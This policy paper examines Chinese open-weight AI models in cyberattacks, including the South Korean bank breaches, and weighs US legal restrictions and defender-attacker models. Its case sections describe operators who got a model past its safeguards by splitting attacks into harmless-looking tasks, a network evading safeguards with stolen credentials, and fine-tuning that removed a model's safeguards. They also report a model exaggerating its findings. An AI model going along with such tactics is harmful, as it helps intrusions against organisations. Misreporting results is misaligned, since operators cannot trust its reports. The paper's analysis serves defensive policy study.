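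The contribution of skill is harder to estimate. The person who spent those 20 minutes was a professional who knew what to ask for and could tell a working exploit from a false claim of one. In another session, a researcher spent less than an hour, spread over a day, directing GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in a popular browser. The model found several that were previously unknown and combined them into a web page that reads files on a visitor's computer. A novice with the same model might have got nowhere or believed the first wrong answer.

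Zhang distinguishes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. A model can substitute for much of the first two, but it does not provide servers that the police cannot trace or associates who will launder a ransom.

The attacker also needs a way into the target, and exploits are only one way. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) found no malware in 82% of the malicious activity the security company detected in 2025. Many intruders used valid passwords and the same trusted services as the victim's employees. Others telephoned their victims. Intrusions that began with a fraudulent call doubled in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, according to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026). A model that writes better exploits is little help to a criminal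 who has already tricked an employee into revealing a password, though it may help with later steps inside the network.

### Substitutes for a missing model

Suppose that GLM-5.3 had never appeared. An attacker who would have used it could have turned to something else, at some cost in ability or secrecy:

| Substitute | What the attacker needs | Main drawback | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
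| Older Chinese open model | Hardware or a host | Weaker at exploits | The host, if there is one |
| Open model from another country | Hardware or a host | Usually weaker still | The host, if there is one |
| Stolen or shared account | A password or access key | May stop working at any time | The account's owner and the developer |
| Closed service, used under false pretences | An account and a plausible story | The developer keeps records | The developer |
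| Ordinary hacking tools | Skill and time | Slower | The target |

The older Chinese models are the easiest substitute because people have already downloaded them. One of them, K3, can sometimes finish a long attack unaided. Attackers would lose more capability by switching to American open models, since even the best of those trails the leading Chinese ones in general ability.

Stolen access gives the attacker a better model. Criminals steal the keys that companies use to reach AI services and run up bills in the companies' names, a practice known as LLMjacking. CrowdStrike recorded one campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. In early 2025 Microsoft described a network it calls Storm-2139. Members of the network used stolen customer credentials to reach Microsoft's AI service, got around the safeguards and resold the access. Their customers mostly wanted sexual images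 of celebrities, but resellers could sell access to hackers in the same way.

Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, recalls that a Discord group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, a closely held model, during its most limited trial. He argues that such breaches give malicious users dangerous abilities much faster than the complex work of adapting an open model with a trillion weights. That was a fair point in July, but by the end of September Anthropic had shown that the adaptation could cost $4,400. Developers can also shut down a stolen account, which they cannot do with a downloaded copy.

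Closed services have also had weaknesses. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites researchers who broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten training examples at a cost of less than $0.20. The paper concludes that restricting open models closes only one route to an unsafe model. That is true, but GPT-3.5 Turbo is old, and a developer who learns of such an attack can screen the training examples or withdraw the fine-tuning service. Open models can also help attackers break closed ones. Bengio and colleagues note that someone can study an open model at leisure to find weaknesses that a similar closed model may share.

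### The South Korean breaches

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions. The breaches came to light on 30 September. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported a week later that they had exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. By 14 October, the regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). Shinhan Bank said the breach affected about 25,000 of its customers, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89.

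Investigators found traces of ARTEX, an open-source tool made in China for testing a network's defences by attacking it. ARTEX can automate the search for weaknesses and work out a route through the network (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*). ARTEX needs a language model to direct it. *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that CrowdStrike examined the attacker's files and found that the main model was DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI, through Anthropic's program Claude Code.

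The attacker mostly used something other than GLM-5.3, even though GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model at writing exploits and had been available for a month. The systems that CrowdStrike named were a loan inquiry service for brokers and a mobile work-support system for employees, and attacking them may not have required the model best at writing exploits. The supporting tools came from both China and the United States. Without access to GLM-5.3, this attacker would have lost a secondary tool.

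The evidence about the models is good because it comes from the attacker's own files, but the evidence about who the attacker was is weaker. CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, based on the Chinese-language prompts and the use of ARTEX, which anyone can download. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that on 8 October the police were still trying to establish whether the attacker was one person or an organised group. The full extent of the breaches was also unconfirmed, so CrowdStrike's findings may not apply to every firm on the regulator's list.

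The Korea Times did not report whether the attacker ran a private copy of the DeepSeek model or sent requests to a hosting service. The difference matters for policy because a service's operator could have seen the requests and closed the account, while no one but the attacker could have controlled a private copy.

The Korean case doesn't establish President Lee Jae Myung's claim that AI now lets people without specialised skills hack with ease. In one session the attacker asked Claude to draft a CV for a security researcher, which suggests some training, though the CV's details may be invented.

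### Espionage and other cases

The best-documented use of a model in espionage involved a closed one. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it confidently linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had noticed the campaign in mid-September. The operators posed as a security firm testing its clients' defences, and broke the work into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic estimated that Claude Code did 80% to 90% of the work, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data, and that people stepped in at four to six decisions in each campaign. The group broke into a small number of the targets.

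Anthropic could describe all this and ban the accounts because the requests had passed through its own service. Its records are strong evidence of what Claude did. Outsiders had less evidence, since Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that would let other companies check its claims. The model's share of the work is also a rough measure, because the operators chose the targets and built the system that ran the attack. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

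A state-backed Chinese group used Claude, an American service that does not allow users in China, presumably because it was better at the job than DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models. The group could have used those models at home, where no American company would have seen what it was doing.

By July 2026 some operators were combining the two. Deepwatch, a security company, describes a campaign by suspected Chinese state operators against government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. The operators used DeepSeek's V4-Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to run commands. Deepwatch was summarising the work of other analysts, who had high confidence in the attribution. The case is evidence that sophisticated groups now use Chinese open models in real operations, but it is hard to tell how much either product contributed because the operators split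 the work between them.

Criminals have used closed services in much the same way. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one person had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to extort them. The person also used the model to help choose which data to take and how much to demand. The evidence again came from the provider's own records.

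An open Chinese model had appeared even earlier in an operation linked to Russia. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software that got instructions from a Qwen model after infecting a computer. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that works for Russian military intelligence. That November, Google described it as the first malware it had seen query a language model during a live operation. The software sent its requests to a copy of Qwen hosted by Hugging Face, so investigators could read the model's name in the code. The model only wrote commands for collecting documents and system details, which any competent programmer could have written into the software beforehand.

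In its October 2025 threat report, OpenAI similarly found that attackers were mostly adding AI to their existing methods to work faster, and had not gained new offensive abilities from its models. The report predates Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, and covers only the use of OpenAI's products.

### Attacks that nobody attributes to a model

These records undercount private use of open weights because of how cases come to light. The developer of a closed model sees the requests and has reasons to publish what it finds, but the developer of an open model cannot trace an incident back to the model, as Tse and colleagues point out. The victim sees commands and stolen files, which don't identify the model. In the Korean case the model's name came from the attacker's files, and in the Ukrainian case it was in the software itself. An attacker who runs a private copy and deletes the files afterwards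 would probably not appear in anyone's report. Claude appears more often than Kimi in two years of disclosures, but the difference therefore reflects Anthropic's monitoring more than criminals' preferences.

Reports can also overstate how often attackers use AI. Security companies sell protection against AI attacks, so they have an interest in finding them. Officials may infer from the speed of an intrusion that an AI agent carried it out, but ordinary scanning software is also fast. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many attacks used an open model, and a rise in reported cases could partly reflect more people looking for them.

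Even a well-documented case doesn't show that the attack would have failed without the model. Park reports that South Korean regulators had reviewed 555 financial firms by 8 October and found security deficiencies at 130, almost one in four. A patient criminal with ordinary tools might therefore have got into some of the same banks. The model's contribution may have been to let one attacker reach more firms in a fortnight. To find out, investigators would have to compare the attack with what the same person could have done without AI, and Zhang notes that such baselines are hard to establish.

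Showing that an attack depended on one particular model is harder still. If investigators proved that the Korean attacker could not have succeeded without AI, they would still have to show that the attacker needed DeepSeek v4.1-flash, despite already having GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6 and Claude Code.

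## What each legal restriction could and could not stop

A government cannot recall a published model file, so a restriction has to apply to people and companies. It can bind the developer, the companies that copy or host the model, the firms that build on it, or the suppliers of chips and training data for the next one. American officials and legislators have proposed restrictions on each of these groups, but most were still only proposals in early December 2026.

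| Measure | Legal basis | Whom it binds | Step it touches | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List designation | Export control law | Suppliers of American goods, software or technology to the listed company | Training | In force for Zhipu |
| Ban on import or use | Emergency powers or a new statute | People and companies in the United States | Copying and running | Floated in the summer |
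| Liability for hosts | Probably a new statute | Model libraries and hosting companies with American business | Copying and running | Proposal |
| Procurement ban | Congress's power over federal spending | Agencies and their contractors | Running, by those users only | Two proposals in Congress |
| Official warnings | None needed | Nobody | Running, by firms that take the advice | Joint advisory out since September |
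| Compulsory disclosure | Undecided | Firms that use Chinese models | Running, by those firms only | Under discussion |
| Limits on chips and remote computing | Export control law | Chip sellers and data-centre operators | Training | New rule since 16 November |
| Blocks on distillation | Developers' terms of service | Customers of closed models | Training | In use at Anthropic and OpenAI |

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) says that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights, and that Beijing's support for open models exploits this gap. The United States does largely lack tools for regulating the files themselves, but it has more legal power over the American companies that store and run them.

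### Export rules and the Entity List

Export controls mainly regulate what leaves the United States, while a Chinese model comes into the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and they also cover some foreign products made with American technology. Even if BIS could tie a Chinese model's weights to American technology, section 734.7 of the export regulations exempts software that is already in wide circulation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links this exemption to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

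The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) placed controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models but did not cover published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule four months later. According to Tech Policy Press, open weights have escaped such controls because nobody can contain their distribution after publication.

Entity List designation restricts what can be exported to a company, such as American chips, software or technology. The company may still publish its models, and anyone may still download them.

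The Commerce Department added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, but this did not stop the company from releasing GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 more than a year later. CAISI, which is also part of the Commerce Department, had no trouble getting these models for its tests, and neither did Irregular or Anthropic. People could still download GLM-5.3 in late October, when EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that two Chinese ministries wanted export controls on AI cyber tools.

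Designation did not stop Zhipu from publishing models, but it may have slowed the company down. Nobody knows what Zhipu would have released with free access to American chips. Until November 2026, the controls also did not stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, in other people's data centres, even if they could not buy the chips themselves.

Designation does not stop attackers, in the United States or abroad, from using a model that has already been released. American firms may also legally keep using it. Their main legal concern would be what they send to Zhipu, because giving its engineers technical help could require a licence.

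There have still been calls to list more companies, including one, reported by The Edge Singapore, for the Commerce Department to assess DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the department had listed no one over distillation by mid-October. China's commerce ministry said that month that it firmly opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Listing Moonshot might delay its next model, but K3 would remain available.

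### The June directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 a Commerce Department restriction led Anthropic to switch off two AI models. On 12 June the department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which it uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for something. The letter covered access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everybody.

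The government was apparently worried about a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

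A single letter to Anthropic had cut off a model that the company had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If Moonshot had received such a letter on 28 July, the day after it published K3's weights, it could have complied by closing its own service and deleting the model's page on Hugging Face. But other hosting companies, and everyone else who had downloaded the model, would still have had their copies.

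The directive's legal basis was also doubtful, even for a hosted model. The department cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and another power over items that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access. This suggests that BIS did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive.

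A Harvard Law Review essay raises similar doubts based on what a user receives. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. The government could respond that access amounts to handing over the technology, because enough answers would let a rival distil the model. The essay compares this with ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

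According to the essay, giving a foreigner secret model weights probably counts as releasing technology under American export law. That law is therefore strongest over weights that an American company has kept secret, which are the hardest for criminals to get.

### Bans on import and use

A ban on Chinese models would need a different legal basis. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Executive Order 13873 declared one in 2019 over foreign adversaries' technology in American networks. According to Harvard Law Review, the order is a poor basis for the Anthropic directive because the order's drafters had imports in mind. That objection does not apply to Chinese models, which are imports.

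But an exception in IEEPA, the Berman Amendment, stops the president from using the act to control "informational materials". The plaintiff in the June lawsuit argues that the exception covers Fable 5, and the essay finds this at least arguable. The argument looks stronger for published weights, which anyone can copy and pass on, much like a book. In 2020 a federal judge relied partly on the exception to block an order against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. But it is far from obvious that a court would treat a file of 2.8 trillion numbers the same way as a video.

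Sanctions on a developer would run into the same exception, but they could still affect business dealings with it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration might sanction Chinese companies it found guilty of theft through distillation. The House committees note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A big American firm could not easily negotiate with a sanctioned company, so it might have to give up the model, but the sanctions would not affect a criminal who ignores the licence.

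Congress can avoid the Berman Amendment by passing a new statute, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025 because of the government's concern about the data TikTok collected on Americans. That concern hardly applies to a company that runs K3 on its own servers, so the government would have to defend a ban on K3 on other grounds. If it chose misuse, it would have to explain how the ban helps when attackers can get the same file abroad.

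Restrictions also face a free-speech objection. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should have First Amendment protections anyway. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning is harder to apply to weights, which nobody reads for their ideas. But in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political publications from communist countries, so the government could not defeat the objection merely by showing that Moonshot is foreign.

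If a ban survived all these challenges, a hospital in Ohio that used K3 to sort its records would stop. A thief in Ohio who used K3 for computer fraud would be committing one more offence, but the police would probably learn of it only after seizing the thief's computer. An attacker in Minsk could still download the model.

The three main federal proposals on advanced AI would have trouble stopping the same attacker. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require approval before release.

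Even if the final definitions cover foreign developers, Zhipu could publish in Beijing without applying for approval, while an American developer of open models, such as Nvidia, would have to wait for it. The regulator could act only against American hosts and users of Zhipu's models. The same limit applies to a proposal in another Tech Policy Press article, which calls banning open models a terrible idea but says their developers should reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

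### Liability for hosting companies

Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This is the most likely of the measures that apply after a model is published to affect an attacker, because some attackers use the same hosts as everyone else.

One argument for a legal restriction is that K3 is so large that most users will have to rent it from companies that regulators can identify and penalise. Many of these companies are American or want American customers. Regulators would not need to find every copy of the model if they could enforce the law against Hugging Face, the big cloud companies and the specialised hosts. Many people already use Chinese models through such intermediaries. The three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to the Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US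 firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

The inconvenience might then deter people who aren't very determined, such as a bored teenager or an angry former employee who finds no easy download or cheap service for K3. Copies would survive on foreign sites, but anyone looking for one would have to find it, trust the file and get the chips to run it. Host liability could also disrupt some attacks by more capable groups. If Hugging Face had withdrawn its copy of Qwen, the malware that Ukraine found in 2025 would have stopped receiving commands until its operators supplied another model.

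Smaller models weaken this case because an attacker who can run GLM-5.3-Flash on a few rented chips doesn't need a company that offers Chinese models by name. The attacker can get the model's weights from ModelScope in China or from anyone who has kept a copy.

Foreign hosts are another way around the law. Congress could put pressure on Nebius, which is based in Amsterdam, because it has American customers to lose. Such pressure would not work on DeepSeek or Zhipu, which sell access to their own models from China. An attacker who moved to one of those services would have to let the developer see the requests, which might put off some criminals. But the move would also put the evidence out of American investigators' reach.

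Enforcement would be hard even inside the United States. A host can recognise an exact copy of a model by its hash, a short code computed from the file. But changing one weight changes the hash, so a compressed or retrained copy with a new name would pass the check. A company that rents out bare chips usually can't tell which model a customer has loaded. To protect itself, it would have to inspect its customers' private work or turn away customers it didn't know.

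According to an article in Just Security, export controls on open models would have a similar result. Developers would have to check who their users were, which would destroy open access, and the controls would still do little about misuse within the United States. Host liability should do somewhat better against domestic misuse, since it applies to American hosts whoever their customers are. The International Center for Law & Economics, a pro-market research group, would drop export controls that fail so that defensive tools can spread.

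Host liability would probably reduce casual misuse of the largest models, though nobody has measured how many would-be attackers give up when a model is hard to find. It would do much less to stop people like the attacker in South Korea, who already had several models to choose from and would not have been delayed for long by a missing download link. Law-abiding firms would be affected first, because their hosts would drop Chinese models rather than risk a lawsuit.

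### Procurement bans, warnings and disclosure

The government can refuse to buy Chinese models without forbidding anyone else to use them, which avoids most of the constitutional problems. Zhou describes two such proposals. One is the China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on 1 October, which would stop federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write the rules. The bill makes exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research, so CAISI could presumably keep testing GLM.

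The second proposal is section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence authorisation bill for 2027. It would apply to the Defense Department and names ten Chinese developers, including Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It would also cover "derivative models", whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model, so a supplier could not rename Qwen and sell it to the Pentagon.

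It could also cover products that few buyers think of as Chinese. Anysphere, which SpaceX has since bought, built Cursor's Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. The Defense Department might have to stop using Composer 2, depending on what counts as "substantially". Other suppliers might not know which models theirs were built on.

The House committees want to go further, and their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley. Such a rule could protect a power company from hidden behaviour in a model that it runs itself. It would not protect the company from a criminal using GLM-5.3, because the rule would apply only to federal contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Zhou expects procurement rules to influence other firms too, since a company that sells to both the government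 and private customers may prefer to offer them all one product without Chinese models.

The government can issue official warnings without a new law. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory. The Next Web reported that month that the advisory accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee lists the advisory among the evidence for its investigation. The bill that Congress advanced in September would also publicize the risks of Chinese models.

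Warnings can change what a cautious company buys, but the government hasn't consistently avoided Chinese models itself. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. Attackers can also learn from a warning which models are worth having, but this matters little in practice because developers already advertise their models' scores.

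Compulsory disclosure would put more pressure on companies. The Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy have discussed making firms such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters in November. Officials hoped to discourage companies from using the models without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. Airbnb said it runs mostly American models and uses its few Chinese ones only through approved American providers.

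A disclosure rule might show officials where Chinese models are in use. Attackers would ignore it, whether they were in the country or abroad. Law-abiding firms would have to weigh the money they save by using a Chinese model against the embarrassment of disclosing it.

### Chips, remote computing and distillation

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints, which are places the capability has to pass through and where someone is subject to American law. No such place exists for the copies of GLM-5.3 already on private machines. Its successor still needs many chips, and American companies design the best ones. The successor also needs access to American models if Chinese developers rely on distillation.

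On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies and other restricted organisations from using advanced American chips remotely. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it in a press release, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The rule could revive the argument over remote access that followed the June directive, but the department's position looks stronger this time because chips have been on its control lists for years.

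Reports of delays came within two weeks. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, might not appear until 2027, and that the time between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to twelve or more. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also named DeepSeek among the companies facing delays, and attributed the delays partly to OpenAI and Anthropic tightening their blocks on distillation.

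If these forecasts are right, upstream limits would make an attacker in Minsk wait as long as one in Chicago, which no other measure here can do. But a rule from mid-November can hardly be the whole reason a model missed a November launch, because Zhipu would normally have done most of the training by then. Either the trouble started earlier, or the company lacked computing power for the last stages of training or for serving customers. A shortage of computing power for serving customers would delay Zhipu's paid service more than the release of a downloadable model.

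Lengthening the gap between Moonshot's releases from six months to twelve would give defenders about three more months on average. This estimate assumes that each Moonshot model is four months behind the best closed models when it comes out, and that closed models keep improving at a steady pace. With six months between releases, the newest Moonshot model would be ten months behind just before its successor arrives, and seven months behind on average. With twelve months between releases, it would be sixteen months behind just before its successor arrives, and ten on average.

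They would gain less if another laboratory released an equally good open model in the meantime, because attackers can use whichever is best. Alibaba might slow down too, since it is under the same chip rules as Moonshot, but those rules don't restrict American developers of open models. If Nvidia or Reflection AI caught up, limits on Chinese training would no longer hold back the best open model.

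American developers have acted against distillation mainly through their own terms and technical defences. Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced several measures in October. It stopped customers from altering the record of a conversation, because such changes had helped them extract the model's reasoning. It also blocked older models' access to newer models' reasoning and built a two-stage system to detect bulk extraction. Anthropic cuts suspected distillers' quotas, then bans them, and may charge them for requests that return nothing useful.

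Anthropic said these steps cut how much reasoning customers could extract by 90% to 99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Its detection system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of what it checks, which could still mean up to a thousand mistakes per million checks. The company also warned that distillers would move to less protected services unless other developers and cloud companies adopted similar defences.

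The House committees' report recommends that the government add penalties for illicit extraction, set durable rules and work with allies. Allies matter because a distiller can open accounts through a company in a third country. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, has suggested that the companies' own defences could reduce the need for the government to step in, according to Zhou.

It is hard to say how much this will slow Chinese models. The committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to extraction, but Lambert thought the dates made it unlikely for K3. Anthropic's figures on how much reasoning leaves its service don't show how much worse the next GLM will be at writing exploits without it. Chinese laboratories can also still train on whatever they collected before October.

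## Whom a restriction delays: attackers or defenders

Withholding an AI model reduces misuse only while attackers have nothing equally good. Defenders may have to do without the model too, and if they take longer than attackers to find a substitute, a restriction can leave their systems worse protected than an open release would. Daniel Commey formalizes this argument in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. In his mathematical model, both sides look for substitutes, and whether society gains or loses depends on how soon each side finds one.

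Commey models a developer's decision about how to release its own AI system. A government that bans foreign weights after their publication is in a different position, so Commey's model needs some adapting to fit that case.

### How long each side waits

Suppose a developer offers a powerful model only through a closed service. Sophisticated adversaries can try to steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign release. Defenders without access can try some of the same routes, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software has less money and obeys the law. Commey represents all of a group's routes with one number, λ (lambda), the rate per year at which the group finds an adequate substitute, so the average wait is 1/λ years.

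In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average (rate λ_S = 0.95) and defenders about 1.43 years (rate λ_D = 0.70). Commey chose these rates for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

Early access is worth more than late access, so Commey discounts the future at a rate ρ (rho) of 0.35 a year. Access a year from now then counts for about 70% as much as access today. A group's total access under a restriction, in discounted years, is:

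A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

This comes to 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30) ≈ 2.09 discounted years for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05) ≈ 1.90 for defenders. Anyone who had the model from the first day would get 1/0.35 ≈ 2.86. Adversaries therefore lose about 0.77 discounted years to the restriction, and defenders lose about 0.95.

Adversaries end up with more access than defenders whenever λ_S is even slightly larger than λ_D, which Commey calls "access inversion". Access inversion doesn't prove that the developer should release the model, because the restriction still takes some access away from adversaries. Someone who thinks that a year of attacks does far more damage than a year of better defence can prevent would still favour the restriction.

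### What a release adds by a given date

A release helps a group at a given date only if the group would otherwise still lack a substitute. The chance of that after t years is e^(−λt), so if the model's usefulness to the group is q, the release adds q·e^(−λt).

| Group | Rate of finding substitutes | What release adds after one year, if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.39 |
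| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | close to 0 | close to 1 |

Opportunistic attackers gain the most from a release because they have few other ways to get a capable model. They don't steal weights or set up front companies, and they attack only if a capable model is easy to get. Their λ is close to zero, and since e^0 = 1, a release gives them almost the model's full usefulness. A restriction could therefore stop these attackers even if it barely delays a spy agency.

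Defenders gain more than sophisticated adversaries in this example, but other inputs can reverse this. If defenders find substitutes quickly (λ_D = 1.5) and adversaries slowly (λ_S = 0.2), a release adds about 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders after a year. Adversaries can also gain more when the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

Whether a release helps adversaries or defenders more also depends on the period considered. Commey's baseline assumes the model is slightly more useful to adversaries (q = 1.10) than to defenders (q = 0.95). With those values, a release helps adversaries more during the first seven months and defenders more after that. Two officials could therefore use the same numbers and disagree about the release if one is worried about the coming winter and the other is planning for the next three years.

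These figures measure capability, and some groups can do more damage than others with the same amount. Commey would compare the groups by multiplying each one's gain by the harm or protection that each unit of capability produces. Opportunistic attackers gain the most per person but may do little with it.

Lohn's *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026) gives a reason to worry less about the number of attackers. In its model, an attacker must get through every layer of a target's defences. If each layer fails 43% of the time, five attackers have roughly a one in 1,000 chance of breaching ten layers. If there were a thousand times as many attackers, about eight more layers would restore nearly the same odds. But a firm with only two such layers would have a 64% chance of being breached by the original five attackers alone. Many of opportunistic attackers' targets probably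 have similarly weak defences.

### When both sides get the same model

A public release gives attackers and defenders the same tool, and theorists disagree about which side benefits. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model what happens when both sides invest more in finding software flaws. When investment is low, the attacker benefits by finding flaws the defender has missed. When it is high, the defender has found most of the flaws, leaving the attacker few to use. They compare this to a border wall, where covering the whole border is worth much more than twice as much as covering half.

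On this view, an open model could help a major browser maker that can search all of its code for flaws, and hurt a company that has never searched its own. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that defenders' eventual advantage depends on companies investing in defence.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, are more pessimistic about giving both sides the same model. In their game, an attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare hardly changed. A faster attacker had more time to do damage before users installed the patch.

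That result depends on the game's assumption that a shipped patch takes about nine weeks to reach every user, whichever AI model the defender has. Garfinkel and Dafoe studied the discovery of flaws, where more effort can eventually leave the attacker with nothing to find. Their optimism therefore applies best to software that updates itself, while the pessimism of Landolt and colleagues applies best to equipment that someone has to update by hand.

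The evidence so far does not strongly support either side. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined a decade of public vulnerability records and found that disclosures more than doubled in 2026, but that the times from report to fix and from disclosure to attack had not changed noticeably. Most of those records predate GLM-5.3, so they provide little evidence about what happens when attackers can download a model of that quality.

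### The race to deploy protection

A developer can also let selected organisations use the model to find and fix their own security flaws before everyone else gets it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this kind of policy "differential access", which means shaping who can use a capable AI system so that cyber defenders have the advantage.

Software companies have long done something similar with individual flaws. A researcher who finds one usually tells the maker privately and waits about 90 days before publishing the details. Landolt and colleagues trace the theory behind this delay to a 2008 paper by Arora, Telang and Xu, who found that the best deadline is long enough for the maker to write a patch but short enough to make it hurry.

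The arrangement works if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. That used to be fairly likely, since one estimate cited by Lbath and colleagues is that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. It is less likely that nobody else will match a whole AI model, because several laboratories are trying to build its equal. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned against assuming that lessons from the disclosure of software flaws carry over to AI research. They argued that the effect of disclosure depends on whether others would discover the same thing independently and whether an adequate defence is possible.

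For a defender-first window to give a real head start, defenders have to finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ (mu) and the window lasts τ (tau) years, the chance of this is:

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The formula multiplies two chances. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes, since together they finish at a rate of μ + λ_S. The fraction in front is the chance that the defenders finish first.

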